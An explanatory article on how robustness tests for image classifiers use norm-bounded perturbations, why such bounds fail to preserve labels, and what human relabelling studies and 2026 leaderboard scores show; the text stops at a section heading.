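# Variety and label preservation in out-of-distribution robustness tests for image classifiers

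## What a robustness test measures and how it can mislead

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list. Developers build one by running many labelled images through a neural network and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on other images from the same collection. A robustness test measures how well the classifier does on images that differ from that collection but still belong to one of its classes. Classifiers in use often receive such images because of fog, odd camera angles or dirty lenses, and some people deliberately alter images to evade them.

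The simplest example is MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each centred on a black background. The training distribution is the range of images that such a collection is drawn from, together with how often each kind occurs. A white 3 in the middle of a black square belongs to this distribution, but a 3 in the corner of a grey square is out-of-distribution, although anyone can read it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the training distribution as only part of the set of images that people can label. Robustness tests use images from the rest of that set.

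"Out-of-distribution" can refer to covariate shift, which robustness tests deal with, or to semantic shift, which has little to do with robustness. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the images that leaves the relation between image and label the same. *COOkeD* (2025) describes it more plainly as known classes appearing with different lighting, style or quality. Semantic shift brings in new classes, such as a letter Q shown to a digit classifier. Robustness tests don't deal with this kind of shift because the classifier has no right answer to give for a Q, although it will still give an answer. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) notes that a classifier of animal pictures returns an animal for a photograph of a car and raises no error.

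### The labelling oracle and the allowed set

To score a classifier on an altered image, a tester has to know what the image now shows. Theorists assume a labelling oracle, an ideal judge of what every image shows. Tramèr and colleagues wrote it as a function $O$ that maps each image to its true class or, if it shows none of the classes, to a "garbage class", $\bot$. An image that $O$ maps to $\bot$ is unrecognisable, such as a scribble that nobody can read as a digit.

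In practice, a group of people serves as the oracle. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, showed each altered digit to two assessors, who picked one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit". Tramèr and colleagues used 40 evaluators and counted a label as changed only when at least 70% of those who saw the image agreed on the new one. Human oracles therefore need a threshold for agreement, and some images don't reach it for either the original label or a new one.

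Given an oracle, we can classify alterations by whether they change the label. Moving a 3 slightly to the left is label-preserving because people still read a 3, while closing its left side until it reads as an 8 is label-changing. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses the words "nuisance" and "semantic" for the same distinction.

The allowed set $A(x)$ contains all the altered versions of an image $x$ that a test permits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this set the starting point of any claim about robustness. Researchers first fix the set of changes, then measure the classifier against it. A perfect allowed set would contain every label-preserving version of the image and nothing else. Real sets have limited variety, which is how much of the label-preserving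 range they cover. Their constraint, the rule meant to keep labels true, also admits some images whose label has changed.

### Measuring the size of a pixel change

The best-studied constraint is a norm bound, a limit on the size of the pixel change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ways to measure that size, with brightness scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

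Take an image of four pixels and alter it in two ways:

| Image | Pixel values | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10, 0.50, 0.70, 0.00 | | | |
| Two pixels altered | 0.40, 0.50, 0.30, 0.00 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Every pixel brightened | 0.35, 0.75, 0.95, 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, two pixels change by +0.3 and −0.4, so the L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. In the bottom row, all four pixels rise by 0.25, so the L2 distance is also $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25^2} = 0.5$. Any L2 bound therefore allows both images or excludes both. An L-infinity bound of 0.3 allows only the brightened image in the bottom row, while an L0 bound of 2 allows only the image in the middle row. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner counted a pixel once in L0 if any of its three colour values changed.

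A test with an L-infinity bound of size $\varepsilon$ has the allowed set

$$A(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

This definition does not refer to what the image depicts. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and they used these three because most earlier work did.

### Worst-case and average-case tests

Two tests can share an allowed set and still give very different scores. A worst-case test searches the set for an image that the classifier under test gets wrong. Write $f$ for the classifier, $(x, y)$ for an image and its label from the distribution $D$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The worst-case error is

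$$E_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\Big].$$

The maximum stands inside the average, so the search starts afresh for each image, and one bad version is enough to count that image as a failure. An average-case test instead draws altered versions from a fixed distribution $r(x)$ over the allowed set, without regard to the classifier:

$$E_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim r(x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\Big].$$

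Suppose the test permits 100 equally likely versions of one handwritten 3, and the classifier misreads one of them. The original image then adds 1 to the worst-case error count and 0.01 to the average-case error count.

Worst-case and average error suit different purposes. A worst-case error of zero guarantees that no permitted change fools the classifier on any image from the distribution, which is what someone facing a deliberate attacker wants. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) studied how classifiers cope with snow, blur and sensor noise, which are not chosen to fool the classifier. They therefore averaged over corruptions meant to approximate those met in the real world. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) recommends reporting both.

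Worst-case figures need more care, because nobody can try every image in a large allowed set. Testers usually follow the gradient, the direction of pixel change that most increases the classifier's error, and restart from many random points. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle course, counting an image as a failure only if the classifier gets more than a chosen share of its altered versions wrong. With that share set at 5%, the 3 above would pass.

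### Allowed sets that are too small or too large

All these formulas compare the classifier's output with $y$, the label of the original image, and none uses the oracle's label for $x'$. The score's validity therefore depends on the allowed set, which a designer can make too broad or too narrow.

A robustness test misses failures if its set of image changes is too small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and have to get past an automatic copyright filter. They crop the picture heavily or film a television screen. Viewers notice but don't mind, because they can still follow the fight. A filter could have a perfect score against invisible pixel changes and still fail against every one of these streams.

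If the set is too large, it includes mislabelled test images, which distort the score in two ways. For example, Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The image's label is still 3, so a classifier loses a point if it correctly outputs 5 and gains one if it misses the change and outputs 3.

Both effects have been measured. Maryam and colleagues ran a search that altered handwritten digits until the classifier's output differed from the original label. One of their image generators, working in large steps, produced 99 apparent failures. The assessors agreed that 73 of these images showed a digit, but that only 36 still showed the original class. For the other 63, the classifier may have been right, or there may have been no right answer.

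A test can also have the opposite effect, giving a classifier credit for ignoring a change that alters the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a classifier that was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any pixel changes of up to 0.4. They altered 100 digits within that bound. The classifier matched the original labels on 96% of them, but it matched the labels people gave the altered digits on only 63%. The proof was correct, but it covered changes that turned many of the digits into other digits.

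Jacobsen and colleagues had already described insensitivity to changes that matter as a separate failure from excess sensitivity to changes that don't. A test that keeps the original label for every image can detect only excess sensitivity. If a change alters the correct label, the test wrongly gives credit to a classifier that still predicts the original one.

An oversized set distorts worst-case error more than average-case error. Suppose a classifier agrees with the oracle on every image showing a class, and 1% of each allowed set, by probability, has changed class while the rest has kept its label. The classifier's average-case error is 1%, but its worst-case error is 100% because a thorough search always finds a mislabelled image.

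Choosing a norm bound of intermediate size does not solve this problem, because some changes that preserve the human label are larger in pixel distance than some that alter it.

### Why tests reuse the original label

Asking people about every altered image would remove the problem, but it would take a great many judgements. Maryam and colleagues needed 364 assessors to judge about 1,800 images twice each. ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich released, applies 75 corruptions to each of 50,000 images, so judging each result once would take 3.75 million judgements. A worst-case test is even harder to relabel because its images depend on the classifier, so each new classifier produces a new set to judge. Tramèr and colleagues made a single set of altered digits and ran all their classifiers on it, mainly because human labels are expensive.

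When a test generator makes a new input, nobody knows the correct output for it, which software testers call the oracle problem. Riccio and Tonella described the usual workaround, in which the generator starts from an image with a known label, changes it in a way that its designers assume won't affect the correct label, and keeps the original label. If that assumption is wrong, the test score doesn't show it.

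### Realism and label preservation

Checking whether an altered image looks real does not establish whether it has kept its label. Riccio and Tonella remarked that a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal, and their experiments with five test generators include clear cases where realism and label preservation did not match. They used two automatic checks that compare an image with the classifier's training data, and they also asked people.

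One generator, DeepXplore, left MNIST digits on backgrounds that were no longer fully black. Each automatic check accepted only 35% of these images. People recognised 81% as digits, and 92% of those kept their original label. Another generator, Sinvad, worked on photographs of house numbers. Both automatic checks accepted all of its images and people accepted 90%, yet only 9% of the images that people accepted still showed the original digit. Sinvad had made convincing pictures of the wrong numbers. (These human figures leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed, about a quarter of Sinvad's.)

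More recently, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, asked people to rate separately how realistic each generated photograph looked and whether it showed the intended class. Their own method, HyNeA, scored 0.79 out of 1 for label preservation and 0.75 for realism, so even the best method lost a good share of its labels. Of two earlier generators, GIFTbench scored 0.46 and 0.44, and Mimicry 0.29 and 0.39. Both measures put the methods in the same order, so poor realism may be a useful warning that labels have been lost. The evidence is thin, though, with 20 respondents and only fair agreement between them.

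Whether an altered image must preserve the original content or look genuine depends on its use. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished attackers who must preserve the content of a given image from those who may submit anything that looks genuine. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, has to preserve the content but can ignore whether the video looks genuine. Similarly, a robustness score requires each image's label to remain correct, even if the image looks unnatural.

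### Three choices in every design

The designer of a robustness test has to decide where the variation comes from, what limits it, and how the labels are checked. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a test in which each of these choices can be changed. An image generator alters a picture's style step by step, in whatever direction worsens the performance of the classifier under test. A budget limits the number of steps, which was capped at 50 in their experiments. After each step, several trained models vote on whether the picture still shows its original class, and the process stops at the last version that passes. A transformation as simple as a rotation could replace the image generator, and paid annotators could check the labels instead of the models.

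The choices depend on one another. A tight limit on how much an image may change reduces both variety and the need to check labels. With a looser limit, or a source such as newly collected photographs, the test has more variety but relies mostly on the label checker to keep labels correct, so the checker's mistakes affect the score.

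## Why a norm bound leaves out harmless changes and has no right size

Researchers usually constrain worst-case tests with a norm bound, partly for convenience. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, point out that a norm needs no knowledge of the task, is easy to calculate and permits efficient search. But because a norm contains no information about the task, it cannot distinguish a change of lighting from a change of subject.

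### What a norm bound offers

A norm bound defines exactly which altered versions of an image are allowed. Two laboratories that use the same photographs and an L-infinity bound of 8/255 therefore allow the same altered images. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so this bound lets each pixel value change by at most eight steps, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few lines of code can check whether an image is in the allowed set, whereas no program can reliably do this for a set such as "all pictures in which people still see a goldfinch".

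The set is also easy to search. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from the original image and repeats two moves. It shifts every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss $\ell$, a measure of its error, and then moves the result to the nearest image in the allowed set:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{A(x)}\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

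The second move, the projection $\Pi$, is simple for an L-infinity bound because it treats each value separately. With a bound of 0.03 and steps of 0.02, a pixel value of 0.50 might rise to 0.52 and then to 0.54, which the projection would reduce to 0.53. For an L2 bound, the projection shrinks the whole change by a single factor. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) uses a version that needs no projection, because its $n$ steps of size $\varepsilon/n$ can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$.

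Norm bounds also allow proofs. Suppose a classifier's score for its chosen class is 3 points above the runner-up's, and this lead can shrink by at most 6 points per unit of L2 distance. Then no change smaller than 3/6 = 0.5 can change the chosen class. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to already trained classifiers. The 6-point rate only has to hold near the image, but someone has to estimate it, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

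Finally, a fixed bound makes scores comparable. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks classifiers from many research groups by their accuracy under the same bound and the same attack. Before it appeared in 2020, researchers had published more than 2,000 papers in the field but had little agreement on which methods worked.

### Harmless changes outside the bound

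Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, and add 0.1 to every value. The photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. It now looks a little brighter, and nobody would give it a different label. The L-infinity change is 0.1, or 25.5/255, about three times the common bound of 8/255. The L2 change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528 \times 0.1^2} \approx 38.8.$$

If an image is brightened by 0.1, pixel values above 0.9 stop at 1, which slightly lowers the L2 norm of the change. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 allows uniform brightening of at most about 0.03, so a classifier could pass every test within that bound and still misclassify a scene when someone turns on a lamp.

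Movement produces even larger distances. If a photograph contains a sharp edge between pure black and pure white, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, the largest L-infinity change possible. A slight rotation can do the same. Laugros and colleagues collected changes that affect camera images in video surveillance, on production lines and on the road, including blur, rotation, shifts, partial obstruction, and changes in brightness, contrast and colour. Fog lightens dark areas across the whole picture, and snow turns scattered pixels almost white. A bound of 8/255 excludes nearly all of these changes at ordinary strengths.

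In an extreme case, Muthukumar and colleagues separately applied random noise, motion blur and stronger colours to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L-infinity change of 240/255. The fruit remained recognisable in all three pictures, but another alteration of the same size changed the picture's class. A bound wide enough for the three harmless changes would be 30 times the usual one and would let any pixel value between 0.06 and 0.94 move to any other value from black to white.

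### Why no radius works

Increasing a norm bound's radius, $\varepsilon$, enough to include the brightened photograph also includes pictures of other things. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues edited two ImageNet photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. The L2 changes were 19 and 22, about half the 38.8 for harmless brightening.

Tramèr and colleagues did not state the image size or the pixel scale, and the comparison depends on both. Their scale can't have run from 0 to 255, because a distance of 19 would then equal only 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, far too little to replace a bird. If it ran from −1 to 1, their distances would halve on the scale from 0 to 1, and the contrast with brightening would grow. Larger images would also increase the contrast, since the same brightening of a 299 by 299 photograph measures 51.8. The order would reverse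 only if the images were much smaller than ImageNet classifiers normally take.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the problem as a misalignment between the distance and the labelling oracle $O$. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. In symbols, whenever $O(x) = O(x_1)$ and $O(x) \neq O(x_2)$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).$$

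A single exception makes a distance misaligned. The L2 norm is misaligned because the brightened goldfinch image is farther from the original than the pineapple image is.

To see why misalignment rules out a correct radius, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

Suppose that some harmless change has a size $d$ larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. A test with a radius below $d$ leaves out this change, so a classifier can fail on it without lowering its score. A test with a radius of at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$ contains a mislabelled image and rewards the classifier for keeping the old label. Every radius therefore has at least one of these faults, and a radius between the two values has both.

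For the goldfinch, $d$ is 38.8 and $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is at most 19. A radius of 10 excludes the brightened bird, a radius of 25 still excludes it but includes the pineapple, and a radius of 40 includes both. Choosing a separate radius for each image wouldn't help, because the problem already arises for a single image. A norm doesn't account for the direction of a change, which Muthukumar and colleagues try to capture with a measure called Projected Displacement.

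The L-infinity and L0 norms have the same defect. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Co and colleagues in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. The harmless brightening above is larger, at 25.5/255. Under L0, brightening has the maximum possible size because it changes every pixel, but changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5.

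### Why an aligned distance would already be a classifier

Another distance measure might match human judgement better than a norm does, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one that matches it perfectly is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They did this by showing how to convert each into the other.

Suppose that someone has a perfectly aligned distance for handwritten digits. Choose one clear image of each digit, so that there are ten reference images $r_0, \dots, r_9$. To classify a new digit $q$, measure its distance to all ten and output the label of the nearest. If $q$ shows a 7, it shares its label with $r_7$ and with none of the others. By the definition of alignment,

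$$\mathrm{dist}(q, r_7) < \mathrm{dist}(q, r_j) \quad \text{for every } j \neq 7.$$

The nearest reference is therefore always the right one, however untidy or unusual the 7 is. Together, the distance and the ten pictures form a classifier that classifies every digit correctly.

Conversely, any perfect classifier $f$ gives an aligned distance. The distance between two images is 0 if $f$ gives them the same label and 1 if it gives them different labels. Because $f$'s labels are always correct, two images are at distance 0 exactly when they have the same true label.

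A designer therefore can't expect to find a perfect distance and then use it to test imperfect classifiers, since a distance that preserves labels in every case would already solve the classification task. The lemma still allows a better constraint than L2, namely a distance that puts fewer pairs in the wrong order.

### High scores at an oversized radius

Low scores do not always reveal that a radius is too large. An oversized radius makes the test count correct answers as errors, so a good classifier should score badly, but Tramèr and colleagues constructed a mathematical example in which this does not happen.

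In simplified form, each input has two features that matter. The first is either −½ or +½, and its sign is the true label. The second is either −1 or +1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset used for training and testing, it nearly always has the same sign as the label. A classifier that reads only the second feature therefore gets almost every test input right. It also withstands any L-infinity change of up to 0.99, because reversing the sign of the second feature takes a change of more than 1. But a change of just over ½ reverses the sign of the first feature, which changes the true label. The classifier therefore scores nearly perfectly at a radius of 0.99, even though an attacker within that radius can make every one of its answers wrong.

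Tramèr and colleagues suggest a counterpart in MNIST. The number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in that dataset, and an L-infinity change of 0.4 doesn't disturb this clue much, but it is probably a poor guide for handwritten digits in general. They also found that classifiers had more trouble scoring well at large radii when small rotations and shifts were added to the pixel changes, so more variety can expose an oversized bound.

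*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a cruder way to score well. A program can round every pixel to black or white, at a threshold of 0.5, before it classifies a digit. This removes most limited pixel changes, so the classifier is very robust under an L-infinity bound. But it also removes faint strokes, so a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people can become the same image.

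### A limit on every labelling rule

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit that applies to any rule for sorting images into classes. They considered every possible image of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour values per pixel, most of which look like static on an old television. They called a class interesting if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. For any interesting class and any $c > 0$, fewer than a share $2e^{-2c^2}$ of its images keep their class under every change with a $p$-norm of up to

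$$\big(2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n\big)^{1/\max(p,1)}.$$

Here $p = 0$ counts the values that change, and $p = 2$ gives the L2 distance. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with $c$ set so that the share is 1%, the formula gives about 634 of the 150,528 values, or 0.4%. Changing that few values can move more than 99% of the images in an interesting class out of it. A second theorem, which accounts for the number of brightness levels, gives an L2 distance of about 6.3 for ordinary 8-bit images, roughly a sixth of the distance for harmless brightening.

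The proof treats every image as a point and links two points if the images differ in exactly one value. In such a graph, a set containing at most half the points has most of its members near its edge. If many images in a class of this size were far from the edge, every point within a certain number of steps of them would also belong to the class. But there are more points within that many steps than in the class, which is a contradiction.

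Human labelling is also a rule for sorting images, so the limit applies to it. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who looks at images on a monitor and gives each one a label or none. The system stores every answer, so a repeated image gets the same label. Since most possible images look like static, the person leaves at least half of them unlabelled, and the labelled ones together form an interesting class. Most of these labelled images can therefore become unrecognisable through a small change. Dai and Gifford connect this result with line drawings, where a few thin strokes can add a parachute to a photograph or to static. They conclude that a classifier that matches human vision should not withstand every small change, because human vision doesn't either.

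The theorem has limited bearing on photographs because it gives equal weight to every possible image, and photographs make up a vanishingly small part of the total. It doesn't give the distance from a particular picture of a goldfinch to the nearest picture of something else. It shows that no large L0 or L2 radius is safe for nearly all images a person could label. But it puts no useful limit on L-infinity changes, because the formula approaches 1 as $p$ grows, and 1 is the full range from black to white. It therefore doesn't show that an L-infinity radius of 4/255 or 8/255 is too large for photographs.

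### What a small bound can establish

If the radius is small enough that every allowed image keeps its label, any failure is an error by human judgement, so a classifier must pass to be robust. Jacobsen and colleagues criticise norm bounds but still call robustness within them "a useful benchmark task".

In late 2020, RobustBench listed an ordinary network that correctly classified 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Under attack with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0.00%. That bound is well below 25/255, a size of change that misled people about such images in 2018 work cited by Tramèr and colleagues.

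Small bounds also suit security claims about attackers who can make only faint or very limited changes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* also counts stickers on traffic signs among the threats that an L2 bound covers. An L2 bound can cover small or low-contrast stickers, but a radius large enough for bold ones starts to admit new objects. For example, changing every value in a 20 by 20 pixel patch by 0.5 gives an L2 distance of $0.5\sqrt{1{,}200} \approx 17.3$. The patch covers only 0.8% of a 224 by 224 photograph, yet its distance is close to the 19 that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple. Some attackers, such as those who stream pirated boxing matches, have no reason to keep their changes small.

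### Leaderboard scores in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 robust classifiers on the four norm-bounded leaderboards in July 2026. The newest entry was from 2024, and versions of MeanSparse, a method from that year, ranked first on all four. CIFAR-100 in the table resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images and bound | Top entry, under attack | Top entry, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
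|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Even a very narrow set of allowed changes is hard for the best listed classifiers. On ImageNet, the bound permits uniform brightening of less than 0.016, yet the top classifier fails on more than a third of the photographs. Progress has been slow. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity bound, the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, the best entry in late 2020 scored 65.87%, and the 2024 leader gained about another nine points. Muthukumar and colleagues say the scores have plateaued and doubt that 100% is achievable or desirable under a norm bound.

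These scores are upper limits, like any result from an attack. The leaderboards use AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* introduced a search that can leave the bound temporarily, as long as the final image lies inside it. In tests on 105 robust classifiers, this search succeeded more often than AutoAttack, so some of the published scores are probably too high.

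A score also means little without its radius. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for a network design called PreActResNet-18, trained on attacked images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.95% at a radius of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Guessing would give 10%, so the same design looks moderately robust at 8/255 and nearly useless at 32/255, and no theory determines which radius to use.

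Norm-robust classifiers also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design and found an average gap of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the leaderboard. This loss might be acceptable if norm robustness carried over to other changes, but the evidence for that is mixed at best. Laugros and colleagues concluded in 2019 that robustness to small adversarial changes is independent of robustness to blur, rotation and similar changes, though their networks were small by present standards and sorted animals into only five groups.

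Newer classifiers still don't divide images into classes the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong ImageNet classifiers, each trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, and asked 60 people which of the two classes each picture showed. Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to separate it from another classifier. The majority choice of other participants correctly predicted people's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

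The design partly explains the low figures. When two classifiers give opposite answers, a person can agree with only one of them, so the average has to be near 50%. Even so, a classifier that classified the pictures as people do would have agreed with them in almost all of its pairings, and none of the four came close. Results for 17 other robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, are easier to interpret. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

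## Human studies of whether norm-bounded attacks keep the label

Pixel distance does not follow human judgement, so an attack can change an image's class while staying within a norm bound. Measuring how often this happens at the bounds researchers use requires showing the altered images to people. The main studies that did this used handwritten digits (2020), full-sized photographs (2023) and very small photographs (2024).

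### Turning digits into other digits

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for digits that people would read differently after a change small enough to be allowed in existing robustness tests. Their program, which did not use a classifier, took a test digit, such as an 8, and searched the training images of all other digits for the closest match. Two drawings can differ in many pixels just because one is slanted or off-centre, so the program also tried adjusted copies of each training image. It rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, slanted them by up to 20% and resized them by up to 50%. These adjustments should not affect which digit an image shows.

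Suppose the closest match to an 8 is a 3. For the L0 version of the attack, the program marked every pixel where the two images differed by more than 0.5 and grouped these pixels into clusters. One cluster might be the stroke that closes the left side of the 8, which must be removed to make a 3. Other clusters only reflect differences in handwriting. The program applied each combination of clusters to the 8, and an image generator trained on digits scored how plausible each result was as a 3. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in a median of 25 out of 784 pixels.

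The L-infinity version is simpler because the bound applies to each pixel separately. The program picked a target digit that resembles the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, aligned it with the original, and moved the original's pixels towards it as far as the bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound.

Each of the 40 evaluators labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

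| Images | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The evaluators agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 original images. At a bound of 0.4, the automated images changed people's answers 37% of the time, and the handmade images did so more than twice as often. The lower rate therefore reflects the weakness of the program, and most digits probably have a version within that bound that people would label differently.

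The pixel values plausibly explain the steep rise between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.3, an erased white stroke fades only to 0.7 and a new stroke on black reaches only 0.3, so the old shape is still much brighter than the new one. At 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the difference in brightness is half as large.

The classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a bound of 0.4 agreed with people on 63% of the automated images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) but on only 12% of the handmade ones, which is close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

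### Excessive invariance

The certified classifier's failure is an example of excessive invariance, a term from the 2018 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues. A classifier is excessively invariant if its output stays the same after a change that alters the true class:

$$f(x^*) = f(x) \quad \text{while} \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x).$$

In a 2019 follow-up, Jacobsen and colleagues described the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every image. No attack can change its answer, but the classifier is useless because it ignores the image.

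The 2018 paper showed that accurate classifiers have a milder form of the same fault. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, from its final numbers to an image. Its answer depends on only a small fraction of those numbers, one for each class. They combined the deciding numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. A gradient search produced similar results for ResNet-152, a standard network that can't run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding some features that predict the label but not for using the others.

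Those pictures were not held to a norm bound. Tramèr and colleagues considered only changes within a bound, because otherwise any digit that a classifier already misreads would count as an example of excessive invariance. They found that, within the bound, training for robustness made excessive invariance worse. One network trained on attacked digits at a bound of 0.3 scored 92% in a standard worst-case test at that bound. But its labels matched people's on none of the digits that people had relabelled at 0.3, while an ordinary network's labels matched on 33%. Another design, Binary-ABS, scored 60% in a standard test at 0.4, but its labels matched people's on only 8% of the relabelled digits, against 51% for the ordinary network.

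Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at bounds from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the bound rose. Even training at bounds below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but networks trained at large bounds still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network. One would expect this because the training method presents altered digits with their original labels. If the bound is wide enough to turn a 3 into a 5, the network learns to label some 5s as 3s.

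Evidence of the same effect in colour images is weaker. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make small changes that turned CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers into other classes. Networks trained for robustness often kept the original label, and did so more often as their training radius grew. On the house numbers, training collapsed at L2 radii of 0.5 and above. Many of these images could be turned into another digit by a change of about 1. Allowed sets of radius 0.5 around two such images would meet halfway, where the same image would have to be given two different labels. Yeats and colleagues suspected a link of this kind between the nearby images and the collapse but did not test it. They also used ordinary classifiers, not human raters, to confirm that the class had changed, and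 their generator sometimes failed on house numbers.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied classifiers' invariance to changes that destroy the image. His search moves an image at least a chosen distance from the original while keeping the classifier's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 distance of about 16, the classifier still gave the original label every time with almost full confidence. A separately trained network recognised 48.5% of the images, and five people in a pilot study also did worse than the classifier. Training on attacked images did not prevent the effect.

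Borji's search shows how little of a picture the classifier needs to label it. The search is not especially good at destroying pictures, since random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%. An L2 distance of 16 is 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 0.5, so the result does not directly apply to leaderboard scores.

### CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual bound

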